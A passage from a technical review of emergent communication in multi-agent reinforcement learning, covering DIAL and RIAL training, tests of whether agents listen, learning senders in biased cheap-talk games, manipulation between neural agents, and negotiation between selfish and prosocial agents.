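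Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the problem to agents controlled by neural networks. They point out that if a sender happens on a useful message and the receiver misreads it, the sender gets no reward and learns not to send that message again. One of their tests came from a riddle. A warden keeps prisoners in separate cells and each day takes one, chosen at random, to a room with a light bulb, which the prisoner may switch on or off. The prisoner may also announce that everyone has now been in the room. If that is true, they all go free, and if it is false, they all die. The bulb serves as a one-bit message to the next visitor. In the version with four prisoners and ten days, a single prisoner has 4^88572 possible policies.

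Foerster and colleagues compared two ways of training. In *reinforced inter-agent learning* (RIAL), sending a message is just another action. Each agent uses Q-learning to learn the values of its messages and other actions from the team's reward, with a neural network instead of a table of values.

They use a small example to explain why this can fail. The sender and the receiver each see a random bit, the sender sends one bit, and the receiver picks one of two actions. The reward is +1 for the right action, which depends on whether the two random bits match, and −1 for the wrong one. Both of the receiver's actions earn 0 on average until the message carries information, and both of the sender's messages earn 0 on average until the receiver responds to them. The average correction to the sender's estimates is therefore zero. A lucky run of rounds could still start a code, as it does with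 the urns, but the sender has no other information to learn from.

During training with *differentiable inter-agent learning* (DIAL), the sender's network outputs a real number m that feeds directly into the receiver's network.

1. The receiver's network uses the message to predict the reward for its action, and then compares the prediction with the reward it gets.
2. The training algorithm calculates whether a slightly higher or lower m would have made that error smaller. This quantity is a *gradient*.
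3. The algorithm passes the gradient back through the channel and adjusts the sender's network accordingly.

The gradient depends on what the receiver saw and did in that round, so the corrections do not cancel out even when the average reward is zero. After training, the agents can exchange only zeros and ones, so a positive m becomes 1 and any other m becomes 0. To prepare for this, the algorithm adds random noise to m during training and maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. The noise makes middling values unreliable, so the network learns to send values near the extremes, and rounding them later loses little.

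With three prisoners, both methods found the best policy within 5,000 games, whether the agents shared a network or had one each. In the policy that DIAL found, a visitor after the second day could tell from the bulb whether one or two prisoners had already been in the room. With four prisoners, DIAL with a shared network did best, and RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents without any messages. In another game, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after receiving four one-bit messages. Agents trained with DIAL invented a binary code for the ten digits, while those trained with RIAL failed to learn.

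Later researchers mostly followed the second route. According to *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), DIAL's richer feedback helps agents find codes from less experience. But the method works only if the designer can connect the agents' networks during training, and Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) object in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that it in effect treats several agents as one. DIAL changes the sender's messages in whatever direction reduces the receiver's errors, so a sender that would gain from misleading the receiver could not learn to do so. The sender's honesty is therefore a result of the training method as much as of its incentives.

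### Telling whether anybody is listening

Two trained agents may exchange messages that follow a clear pattern without communicating. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separate two requirements for communication. *Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. *Positive listening* means that a message changes how the receiving agent behaves. Most measures in use at the time detected only signalling, including *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action.

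Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games in which the players' interests only partly agreed. Each round had a new random payoff table for each agent, and both agents saw both tables. They exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. One agent learned to signal clearly which action it was about to take, with speaker consistency well above what random messages would give, so its messages seem useful.

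The experimenters then trained new agents under the same conditions but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. An agent's messages could no longer affect other agents, yet they matched its own actions about as well as before.

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random messages arrive instead of the real ones | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
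| The part that produces messages gets no training | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows show where the pattern came from. Each agent had one network with two outputs, one for its action and one for its message. To choose well, the network had to sort situations by the best action, and its messages reflected that sorting even when the message output was untrained. With separate networks for actions and messages, the pattern almost disappeared. The messages also helped the other agent little, because it could predict its partner's action about as well from the payoff tables.

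To detect listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the *causal influence of communication*. The experimenter holds the situation fixed, changes only the message m, and records how the probabilities of the receiver's actions a change:

CIC = Σ p(m) p(a | m) log₂ [ p(a | m) / p(a) ],

with the sum taken over all messages and actions, and the result then averaged over many situations. If the two messages are equally likely, and the receiver takes action A nine times in ten after x and one time in ten after y, the influence is 0.53 bits. If it acts the same way after both, the influence is zero. In the games above, influence was within 2% of its lowest possible value in 89% of test games with two actions and in 99.9% of those with eight.

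A test of whether the receiver uses messages must hold the situation fixed. For example, a sender might always announce its next action truthfully, and a receiver might always make the best reply. Because the payoffs are random, the best reply to the same announcement varies between the two actions. Across all rounds together, message and reply look unrelated, although the receiver depends on the message every time.

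Agents trained with a channel are probably using it if they earn more reward than agents trained without one, and Lowe and colleagues recommend always checking this. Removing the channel after training is a less informative test. Neural networks often break down on unfamiliar inputs, so a drop in reward may only show that the agents were never trained with a silent channel.

### Paying agents to speak and to listen

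Eccles and colleagues trained their agents with added loss terms based on these two measurements. The agents learn separately, as in RIAL without shared networks, and always receive the same reward as each other.

The first pressure pushes the sender to say different things in different situations. Let H(M) be the uncertainty about its message overall, and H(M | X) the uncertainty that remains once we know everything it has seen and done. Their difference is the mutual information between message and experience. Maximising it directly worked badly, because the best policies leave no randomness in the message at all, and the gradients become infinite there. The sender therefore minimises

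(H(M | X) − H*)² − λ H(M),

where λ is a weight and H* is a target, typically about half the largest possible uncertainty. The sender has to use all its messages about equally often, while its choice in any one situation stays fairly predictable.

The second pressure rewards the receiver for letting messages change its behavior. A separate set of predictions estimates what the receiver would do if it had seen everything except the messages. The receiver earns a bonus that grows with the distance between these predictions and its actual action probabilities.

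The two pressures are meant only to get one agent to treat messages as meaningful before the other does, so that the other has something to learn from. Neither rewards useful communication. A sender can satisfy the first by reporting irrelevant details, and a receiver can satisfy the second by responding to messages harmfully.

In the first experiment, the sender saw a handwritten digit and chose one of 20 messages. The receiver saw the message and a second digit, and had to name the sum of the two digits. Without communication, the receiver could be right only one time in ten. In the second experiment, Treasure Hunt, one agent could see which of four tunnels held a treasure but could not reach it. The other could reach it but saw only its immediate surroundings. Each could send one of five symbols at every step. Eccles and colleagues ran each experiment 50 times and counted the runs in which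 the agents did better than they could have without communicating.

| Pressure | Digit sums: runs that found a useful code | Treasure Hunt: runs that found a useful code | Treasure Hunt: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| On the receiver, to listen | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| On the sender, to signal | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| On both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

Eccles and colleagues also tracked how much each agent stood to gain from the channel during training. Without added pressure, both possible gains stayed near zero. Pressure on the sender raised the receiver's possible gain first and then the sender's, while pressure on the receiver reversed the order. Pressure on either agent can therefore break the deadlock. Rewarding the sender for influencing the receiver, an idea from other researchers, produced no useful code in any of the 50 runs of the digit task. Eccles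 and colleagues suggest that a sender's messages can influence the receiver even if they are unrelated to what the sender has seen.

The baseline of 0% may be too low. A referee for NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, thought the agents without added pressures were poorly set up and that nobody had tried hard to make them work. This criticism applies less to the comparison in Treasure Hunt, where some of the agents without added pressures did find a code.

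The codes were often incomplete. In a typical Treasure Hunt run, the agent that could see the treasure reported only on the rightmost tunnel, and its partner had to search the other three. When the agent sent the symbol for that tunnel, the treasure was there about 75% of the time. This resembles partial pooling, since the pair found a code that was better than none and then stopped improving it. To test whether the partner used the messages, the experimenters replaced them all with that symbol. The partner then reached the tunnel in about 36 steps on average, compared with about 101 with the original messages. In the best run, which had a richer code, the same kind of test cut the time from about 85 steps to 41.

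Eccles and colleagues tested only agents with identical rewards. They note that when interests partly conflict, an agent can be harmed by revealing what it knows and acting on what it hears, because both make it easier to exploit.

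## Learning agents with a biased sender

Crawford and Sobel's theorem lists the possible equilibria between a biased sender and a receiver. It does not describe how players who start without a code and learn only from their payoffs would reach one of these equilibria, or whether they would stay there. Experiments with shared rewards, like those of Eccles and colleagues, cannot show this for a biased sender. Other researchers who have put learners into versions of the biased-adviser game disagree about whether play settles down.

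### Two learners and six states

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) simulated the game with a sender and a receiver that both learn. The state is equally likely to be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The sender has six messages, and the receiver has eleven actions, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The losses are those of the simple model, so the sender's ideal action, or *target*, is the state plus the bias b.

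Each agent keeps a table of estimates and updates it by the Q-learning rule with a learning rate of 0.1. The agents are memoryless, meaning they cannot react to what happened in earlier rounds. Condorelli and Furlan wanted to model a large population whose members meet anonymously, so nobody can build a reputation or punish a liar.

The agents explored using *softmax*, which picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the agent's estimate for that option and τ is the *temperature*. At a high temperature the choice is almost random, and at a low one the agent nearly always takes the option with the highest estimate. The temperature started at 0.1 and shrank by five millionths each round, so the agents eventually stopped exploring. A run ended once both policies had stayed almost unchanged for 10,000 rounds, which usually took less than a million rounds. Condorelli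 and Furlan did 1,000 runs at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5.

With only six states, the best equilibrium changes at four levels of bias. The last column below gives the mutual information between state and message as a share of the 2.58 bits that full revelation would convey.

| Bias | Groups of states that share a message in the best equilibrium | Receiver's loss | Information conveyed |
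|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1 | none (full revelation) | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0; 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 0.0167 | 56% |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 0.0367 | 36% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0; 0.2 to 1 | 0.0667 | 25% |
| above 0.3 | all six (babbling) | 0.1167 | 0% |

Every run met the stopping rule, and most ended in an exact equilibrium. The exceptions occurred mainly at biases near 0.1 and 0.3, where an equilibrium disappears. Even there, an agent could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by switching to its best reply.

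The learners conveyed less information as the bias rose. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they ended in either the best equilibrium or the second-best one, and they tended to drop to the second-best at a bias slightly below the point where the best ceased to exist. At a bias of 0.14, for example, the sender in state 0 gets the action 0 in the best equilibrium, although its target is 0.14. Sending the next message up would get it 0.3, which is only slightly worse, with a loss of 0.0256 instead of 0.0196. Even when the temperature has fallen to 0.01, softmax picks the better of these two messages less than twice as often as the worse, so the sender easily abandons the code.

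The best equilibrium predicted the learners' behavior less accurately when the players' interests were closest. Full revelation is an equilibrium for any bias up to 0.1, but the learners reached it only when the bias was nearly zero. At a bias of about 0.05, they were already using the three-message code in the second row of the table, which gave the receiver a loss of 0.0167 that it would have avoided in the best equilibrium. Slower cooling, which gives the agents more time to explore, brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

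Condorelli and Furlan got broadly similar results with three or nine states, with more messages or actions, and with losses that grow more slowly or more quickly than the square of the error. When they allowed only three messages, the agents tended to settle on the most informative code that three messages permit.

In one variant, where low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver earned less than it would have from babbling, and the sender earned more. Condorelli and Furlan call this surprising and have no convincing explanation, though they suspect that it happens because several actions are sometimes equally good for the receiver. Such ties alone cannot explain the receiver's loss, since equally good actions earn it the same payoff. In any equilibrium, the receiver earns at least as much as it would by ignoring the messages, so either these learners had not reached an equilibrium,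 or the babbling payoff used for comparison was higher than a receiver with eleven actions can get.

### A receiver that always knows the code

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, let only the sender learn. The receiver knows the sender's current policy in every round and takes the best action for it, which is the average state given the message. Their example is a platform such as Airbnb, which sends price suggestions to its hosts. A host can work out how the algorithm makes suggestions before the algorithm changes much, but is too small a part of the market to affect what the algorithm learns. The theory also covers a receiver that learns gradually, if it learns much faster than the sender.

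The simulations have 21 states, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and 21 messages, and the receiver may take any number as its action. The sender uses Q-learning with softmax. It never stops exploring, because the softmax temperature falls to a small positive level and stays there, and the sender also sends a completely random message in one round out of 1,000.

Suppose first that the bias is zero and the players are babbling, so the receiver answers every message with 0.5. By chance, the sender starts to use some message m slightly more often in state 0.2, and the receiver's answer to m falls to 0.49. Sending m now gives the sender a loss of 0.0841 in state 0.2 and 0.0961 in state 0.8, compared with 0.09 for any other message. The sender therefore learns to send m more often in state 0.2 and less often in state 0.8. Both changes lower the receiver's answer to m further, which in turn reinforces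 them. As with the urn players, the accidental pattern grows until the babbling ends.

The process stops at codes that no small change can improve. Calvano and colleagues prove that when exploration is slight enough, the unbiased sender can settle on an equilibrium if and only if that equilibrium meets three conditions:

- If a message covers two states, it also covers every state between them.
- The middle state, 0.5, does not share a message with any other state.
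- Neighbouring groups of states differ in size by at most one.

The middle state gets its own message because the receiver answers 0.5 to any message the sender has no reason to send. Such a message arrives only through random exploration, which is equally likely in every state, so the receiver's answer is the middle value. The sender wants exactly that answer in state 0.5, so it learns to send the message there.

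The least informative code that meets all three conditions gives 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 a message each and groups the remaining states in twos, then threes, then fours towards each end of the scale. It achieves 98% of the possible reduction in loss relative to babbling. In 1,000 runs that started from babbling, the worst result was exactly this 98%, and the median was 98.6%. This guaranteed minimum approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

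This figure somewhat overstates how informative the code is, because squared loss penalizes small errors very little. A receiver that cannot tell 0 from 0.15 loses almost nothing. The code conveys 2.99 of a possible 4.39 bits, or 68%.

Exploration is necessary for learning, but it can keep the sender from revealing everything. Suppose the sender has a separate message for each state but sends a random one in a tenth of rounds. When the receiver gets the message for 0.10, it allows for the chance that the message was random and answers 0.14. It answers the message for 0.05 with 0.095, which is nearer to 0.10, so the sender in state 0.10 learns to understate. The message for 0.05 then stands for two states, and groups form this way near both ends of the scale.

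Calvano and colleagues also started 1,000 runs from full revelation, and none ended there. These runs kept between 98.5% and 99.7% of the possible improvement. By the end of a run, random messages are far too rare to cause understatement. The groups form early, when the temperature is high, and the sender then keeps using them because they are also equilibria. If the temperature falls very slowly, the sender almost always abandons them and reaches full revelation.

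### The escalator

Calvano and colleagues prove that if the sender's bias is more than half the distance between neighbouring states (0.025 with 21 states), the probability that the sender settles on any equilibrium is zero. In every equilibrium with a bias this large, some states share a message, so some messages are left over. In theory a sender can leave these unused or treat them as synonyms, but this learner does not settle on either.

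The receiver answers an unused message with 0.5, which is the target of a sender whose state is about b below 0.5, so that sender will learn to send it. If two messages are synonyms, one will by chance come slightly more often from the lower of the states that use them, and the receiver will answer it with a slightly lower action. Lower states gain more from that change than higher ones do, so the difference grows, as it did under babbling.

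The table below shows what happens next in the six-state game with a bias of 0.12 and four messages, when the sender starts with the best equilibrium. Each cell gives the states in which the sender uses the message, followed by the receiver's answer.

| Stage | Message p | Message q | Message r | Message s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 → 0 | 0.2, 0.4 → 0.3 | 0.6, 0.8, 1 → 0.8 | none → 0.5 |
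| After one move | 0 → 0 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.6, 0.8, 1 → 0.8 | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| After two more moves | none → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0.6, 0.8, 1 → 0.8 | 0.2, 0.4 → 0.3 |

In state 0.4 the sender's target is 0.52, so it switches from q to the spare message s. The receiver now answers s with 0.4 and q with 0.2. The sender therefore comes to prefer s to q in state 0.2, where its target is 0.32, and q to p in state 0, where its target is 0.12. After both switches, it sends p only when exploring. The receiver's answer to p returns to 0.5, and the cycle starts again with p as the spare message.

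Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an "escalator". In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender kept one or more stable groups of states at the top of the scale. In the states below them, the sender kept switching to messages used for higher states, and the messages that fell out of use at the bottom reappeared in the middle.

Both players did better on average in these cycles than in the best equilibrium. The table above suggests why. After the first move, the receiver can tell four groups of states apart instead of three, and its loss falls from 0.0167 to 0.0133. The sender gains equally, because its average loss exceeds the receiver's by b² even out of equilibrium.

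A sender that could commit to its code would choose to tell the whole truth, as an earlier section explained. The learning sender can't commit, but its slow learning partly substitutes for commitment, because it changes its code slowly enough that the receiver keeps up and is never fooled by its exaggerations.

The gain in payoffs has been shown in simulations but not proved, and it depends on a receiver that is always up to date. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if the receiver learned more slowly than the sender, the cycles might expand or collapse into babbling. They also find that a biased sender eventually does worse the more slowly its temperature falls. Slow cooling leads to full revelation when the sender's and receiver's interests match, so a designer who does not know whether they match faces a dilemma.

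In further simulations, each message had a natural meaning, and either the sender faced a small penalty for departing from it or some receivers took every message literally. The sender came to use the messages in their natural sense, but the patterns of communication were otherwise the same, and how much the sender revealed still depended on the incentives.

### Why one pair settles and the other does not

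The two studies use nearly the same game and learning rule, but one finds that play converges to an equilibrium and the other proves that it cannot.

| | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | learns from its own payoffs, at the same rate as the sender | knows the sender's current code |
| Exploration | dies out | continues at a low level |
| States | 6 | 21 |
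| Receiver's actions | 11 | any number |
| Outcome with a substantial bias | settles in or near an equilibrium | never settles |

Whether the code stays put depends on how the receiver answers a message that the sender has stopped using. In the last row of the escalator table, p has just fallen out of use. A receiver that learns from its own payoffs still has the table entries from when p meant state 0, so it answers p with 0. The sender then has no reason to return to p, because in state 0 it gets the same action from p as from q, and in every other state it does worse with p. If exploration has almost ended, no new evidence will change the receiver's answer, and the code stays where it is. In the other study, exploration continues and the receiver recalculates, so the answer to p goes back to 0.5 and the sender in state 0.4 switches messages again.

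The coarse set of actions probably helps too. A receiver limited to steps of 0.1 answers a message with 0.3 whether the average state behind it is 0.30 or 0.31, so two messages can remain synonyms despite small random variation in how the sender uses them. A receiver that can take any action would answer 0.31 in the second case, and the two meanings would begin to drift apart. Condorelli and Furlan found little change with 21 actions, but even those are 0.05 apart.

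Two findings suggest that their agents really settled, rather than freezing in the middle of a cycle as the temperature fell. They checked that the final policies were best replies to each other, and policies frozen mid-cycle would fail that check. Slower cooling also made exact equilibrium more common, although it should make premature freezing less of a problem. Neither study tried the other's kind of receiver, so the explanation based on the type of receiver comes from the logic of the proof, not from an experiment.

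Theoretical work on other kinds of adjustment supports it. In *Converging Better Response Dynamics in Sender-Receiver Games*, there are finitely many states and the players start from full revelation. At each step the sender improves its message in one randomly chosen state, and the receiver best-responds. Every run ends in the same partition, which in the simple model is the best equilibrium for both players. This receiver adjusts as quickly as the one in the escalator, so speed alone does not cause cycles.

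*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar result for players who take turns to best-respond, under Crawford and Sobel's condition for comparing equilibria. It assumes that the messages have an agreed order, like "low", "medium" and "high", which both players must respect. If the sender never says "medium", the receiver must interpret it as coming from the boundary between the states that lead to "low" and those that lead to "high". With a sender who is biased upwards, play converges to the most informative equilibrium, in which the sender uses only the highest messages.

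In both of these processes, nothing keeps moving the meaning of an abandoned message back towards the average state. Equilibrium is therefore a reasonable prediction when exploration dies out or when a shared language fixes what unused messages would mean. In the simulations where exploration continued and the receiver adapted quickly enough, the players earned at least as much as in the best equilibrium.

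### Neural networks on a circle

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks instead of tables, and a game in which the agents' interests can range from identical to completely opposed. The sender's target is a random point on a circle, and the receiver's target is b degrees further round. The receiver sees only the sender's message and then picks a point. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

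With b = 0°, the agents have the same target. With b = 180°, their targets are opposite each other, so their losses always add up to 180°. If no information passes, each agent loses 90° on average.

The sender's message was one symbol from a vocabulary of 64, 128 or 256. The receiver's network could learn from the gradient of its loss, since the loss changes smoothly with its answer. The sender learned by REINFORCE, a method that makes a message more likely when it earns a better reward than usual. Noukhovitch and colleagues did not pass the receiver's gradients back to the sender, as DIAL does, because they considered that an unfair advantage between competitors. For each of seven biases, they ran 100 combinations of settings five times each and reported the combination with the lowest total loss.

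The agents communicated well when b was small and less well as it grew. At 120° they transferred information erratically and in negligible amounts, and at 180° the messages carried no information after some initial instability. This positive result was notable because earlier experiments had suggested that self-interested agents could not learn to communicate without special incentives. However, it describes the best of 100 attempts, not the performance of a typical pair of agents.

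Noukhovitch and colleagues present their results as matching Crawford and Sobel's, and they do match in that more conflict means less information. But they did not work out the equilibria of the circular game, which look quite different. On a line, each interval must be 4b longer than the one before it, where b is the sender's bias. On a circle, the last arc lies next to the first, so the arcs cannot keep growing all the way round. For any bias between 0° and 180°, there is no equilibrium in which the sender divides the circle into two or more arcs and the receiver answers each arc with one point. A forecast based on this usual kind of equilibrium would therefore be that the agents don't communicate, but they did.

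Noukhovitch and colleagues' agents could communicate despite the sender's bias because they kept adjusting to each other. They generally did not converge to one policy, but their losses reportedly stayed low. The paper also cites a proof by Elliott Wagner that play can convey some information without ever converging, even in a zero-sum game, where the receiver cannot benefit from communication in any equilibrium.

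### Communication and manipulation

Noukhovitch and colleagues then replaced the symbols with continuous messages. The sender's network chose the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the message was a number drawn at random from it. These agents had a lower total loss than those using symbols. When b was 120° or 150°, however, the receiver came close to its target while the sender lost nearly b degrees, more than the 90° it would have lost without communication. The receiver had learned to infer the sender's target from the messages, even though the sender gained nothing by making this possible.

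Noukhovitch and colleagues, drawing on biologists' work on animal signals, call a transfer of information *communication* only if both parties benefit. They call it *manipulation* if one party, either the sender or the receiver, exploits the other. The usual measures cannot separate the two, because a low total loss or a strong causal influence of messages on actions shows that information has passed but not who gained from it.

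On the circle, a receiver can leave the sender worse off than silence only when b is more than 90°, because the sender loses b degrees when the receiver knows its target exactly and an average of 90° under silence. In Crawford and Sobel's game with squared losses, the receiver cannot leave the sender worse off on average at any bias. The sender loses b² when the receiver knows the state exactly, and b² plus the variance of the state under babbling. This is why a receiver that quickly learns every new code helps the sender in Calvano and colleagues' game but harms it on the circle when b is more than 90°.

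Noukhovitch and colleagues propose choosing among settings by adding the squares of the two agents' average losses instead of the losses themselves. The two criteria compare as follows when the targets are 120° apart.

| Outcome | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 90° | 90° | 180 | 16,200 |
| Receiver hits its own target | 120° | 0° | 120 | 14,400 |
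| Receiver answers halfway between the targets | 60° | 60° | 120 | 7,200 |

The plain sum is the same for complete exploitation and an even split, because any point between the two targets gives a total of b degrees. The sum of squares is lowest at the halfway point, but it does not rule out manipulation. Complete exploitation still scores better than silence here, and does so until the targets are about 127° apart. Noukhovitch and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, use it only to select settings rather than to train the agents, and advise checking separately that both agents benefit.

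They also plotted all 100 settings, not only the best. With continuous messages, the sender's loss was usually about b degrees higher than the receiver's, as happens when the receiver aims at its own target and the sender bears all the loss from their conflict. With symbols, the two losses were much closer, though the receiver usually did better and some runs were manipulative.

An appendix to the same paper casts doubt on the idea that continuous channels favour manipulation. When the sender's network learned the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance, most of the manipulation disappeared. The losses became more equal, and at 120° and 150° the agents also did better overall. The two versions can express the same messages and have identical payoffs. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the original sender did badly because its variance was hard to train.

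A sender that would be better off silent can always send messages unrelated to its target, so it would do no worse in equilibrium than by staying silent. The manipulated sender was not in equilibrium, and the cause was a weakness in its training rather than its incentives. An equilibrium forecast describes what self-interested agents would do if each had learned its best reply, but in these experiments one agent could exploit the other as long as the other had not learned its own. Noukhovitch and colleagues then applied their requirement that both agents benefit to a bargaining game in which self-interested agents had previously failed to communicate.

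## Selfish and prosocial agents in negotiation

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) introduced the bargaining game in *Emergent communication through negotiation*. Their self-interested agents learned to bargain when they could see each other's offers, but gained nothing from a cheap-talk channel for exchanging symbols. Prosocial agents with the same channel developed a code and reached almost perfect deals. Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. Their conclusion depends heavily on the rules of the game, especially on what an agent could see when it accepted an offer.

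### Dividing peppers, cherries and strawberries

Two agents, A and B, have to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. In each game, the number of each item (0 to 5) and its value per unit to each agent (0 to 10) are random. Both agents see the pool, but each sees only its own values.

Agent A acts on odd turns and agent B on even ones. On its turn, an agent either proposes how many of each item it wants to keep or ends the game by accepting the other agent's latest proposal. The proposer then keeps what it asked for and the other agent takes the rest. Each agent earns the sum of its own values for the items it receives. Both earn nothing if time runs out, or if one accepts a proposal that asks for more items than exist.

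Cao and colleagues first tried a fixed limit of ten turns. This favoured agent A, which could wait until the ninth turn and then demand a lopsided split, leaving B to accept it or get nothing. They therefore drew the limit at random for each game, between 4 and 10 turns, averaging about 7.

The agents could communicate through two channels. The proposal channel shows each agent the other's proposals, which have a fixed meaning and are binding once accepted. The symbol channel is cheap talk. It carries strings of up to six symbols from an alphabet of eleven, and the symbols have no meaning at first. When the proposal channel is closed, the agents still make proposals and an accepted proposal still decides the division, but the agent who accepts it has not seen it.

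Cao and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks, some self-interested and others prosocial, using REINFORCE over 500,000 batches of 128 games. They repeated the training 20 times. At each turn, a network received the pool, its own values, and, through whichever channels were open, the other agent's last message and proposal.

### Two games in detail

Cao and colleagues print a game between self-interested agents that could see each other's proposals. The pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. A unit of each was worth 8, 7 and 1 to A, and 8, 3 and 2 to B. A opened with an impossible demand that included four strawberries. Three more proposals followed, with these values:

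| Proposal | A would earn | B would earn | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B asks for 4 peppers and 2 cherries | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| A asks for 3 peppers and 4 cherries | 52 | 21 | 73 |
| B asks for 4 peppers and 1 cherry | 37 | 35 | 72 |

The game ended with the last of these. B had given up one cherry, which was worth 3 to B and 7 to A. The best possible sum was 77, so the agents reached about 94% of it, though neither was trying to maximize it.

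In the other printed game, the agents were prosocial and had only the symbol channel. The pool held four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, worth 1, 7 and 9 points each to A, and 7, 0 and 10 to B. A sent one symbol repeated six times and made a hidden proposal to keep the cherries and the strawberry, which would have given A 44 points and B 28. B replied with a string of three different symbols. A then repeated its first message, but dropped the strawberry from its hidden proposal. The final division gave A 35 points and B 38, for the highest possible total of 73.

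A gave up 9 points so that B could gain 10. This trade benefits an agent rewarded with the sum of both agents' points, but a self-interested A would have kept the strawberry whatever B's message meant.

### What each channel was worth

The next table gives the average joint reward as a share of the maximum, which the agents reach when each item goes to the agent that values it more.

| Open channels | Self-interested pairs | Prosocial pairs |
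|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Proposals only | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Self-interested pairs earned about 0.73 of the best joint reward, both with no communication channel and with symbols only. A pair would earn about this much (5/6.8) if one agent always took the whole pool, because a unit is worth on average 5 to either agent and about 6.8 to whichever agent values it more. Cao and colleagues report that with symbols only, the two agents alternated at random in taking everything.

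A silent prosocial pair can do much better. A can keep the items it values above 5 a unit and leave the rest for B, which gives a score of about 0.93. Symbols could therefore add only a little. They raised the score from 0.95 to 0.99 out of a possible 1, and the standard deviation across games fell from 0.11 to 0.02.

Visible proposals helped self-interested agents. The two agents got roughly equal shares, each somewhat more than half of what the whole pool was worth to it. Both made concessions. On a scale from 0 to 1, agent A's final reward was 0.24 lower than its opening proposal would have given it, and agent B's was 0.18 lower.

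Prosocial agents did slightly worse with visible proposals than with no channel. When they had a full ten turns, they did better than silent pairs, and Cao and colleagues think the agents were slowly learning to use proposals as messages. With both channels open, prosocial agents scored 0.92, although they could have ignored the proposals and scored 0.99 with symbols, which suggests a weakness in the training method. Cao and colleagues suspect that the agents settled on a decent but inferior strategy because proposals already had a meaning.

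### What the symbols carried

To see what the messages meant, Cao and colleagues trained separate networks to predict each agent's values and the accepted proposal, item by item, from the symbols and the pool.

| Fact to recover | Self-interested pairs | Prosocial pairs | Baseline with blank input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's values | 21% | 26% | 20% |
| B's values | 25% | 81% | 20% |
| Accepted proposal | 94% | 80% | 17% |

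In prosocial pairs, agent B's messages revealed most of its values, while agent A's revealed almost nothing. B had become the sender and A the receiver, though the rules gave them nearly the same position. A compared B's values with its own and wrote the proposal.

A network that saw only the pool matched the 94% for self-interested pairs, so that result doesn't show that they communicated. These agents asked for everything on every turn, so the accepted proposal was a copy of the pool. Most of their messages were a single symbol repeated. For prosocial pairs, the pool alone gave 57%, so the messages did add information.

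Such a probe detects only signalling, and Lowe and colleagues' experiments showed that agents can ignore clear signals. Here the prosocial pairs also earned more with the channel than without it, which suggests that A was responding to the messages.

### A hidden offer is always greedy

The rules largely explain why self-interested agents fail to communicate. When proposals are hidden, B's decision to accept can depend on A's message but not on A's proposal. A therefore does best to ask for every item it values, whatever message it sends. If B accepts, it can expect to get only items that are worthless to A. The same holds when B proposes and A decides.

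An agent could use its symbols to promise half the cherries, but it would gain by taking them all in its hidden proposal. Like the sender who always wants A in the two-state game, it would send the same message whatever it had proposed. In any equilibrium of a single game with hidden proposals, the agent whose proposal is accepted takes almost everything. The other agent accepts only because it expects to do no better by continuing. Talk might still help the agents identify a worthless item, but it cannot produce a fair division.

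The comparison between channels therefore changes two things at once. Visible proposals have a meaning from the start and let each agent refuse a bad deal, and hiding them removes both advantages. The experiment cannot show how self-interested agents would use free symbols in a game where an agent could gain by listening.

In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, agents had no memory of earlier games, so they could not punish an agent whose proposal contradicted its message. The researchers suspected that repeated play would make the symbols more trustworthy because agents would then face a threat of punishment. Reputation in Sobel's model also depends on repeated play.

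### What Crawford and Sobel predict

Cao and colleagues describe their negative result as in line with Crawford and Sobel's theorem, which they take to mean that players whose interests differ by some finite amount should not communicate at all. This is right only if the difference reaches a threshold. In the simple model the threshold is a bias of 1/4, and an adviser with a smaller bias can convey part of what she knows in Crawford and Sobel's partition equilibria.

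The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) repeated the claim that the result corroborates the theory. Silence between self-interested agents would corroborate it only if their conflict were above the threshold, and neither work calculates whether it is in the bargaining game. Crawford and Sobel's theorem does not settle the question, because it concerns one informed sender and one receiver who acts, whereas in the bargaining game both agents have private information and both can end the game. When proposals are hidden, near-total failure follows from the argument about greedy offers, but this depends on the game's rules and implies little about self-interested agents in general.

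### Failure to learn or learned silence

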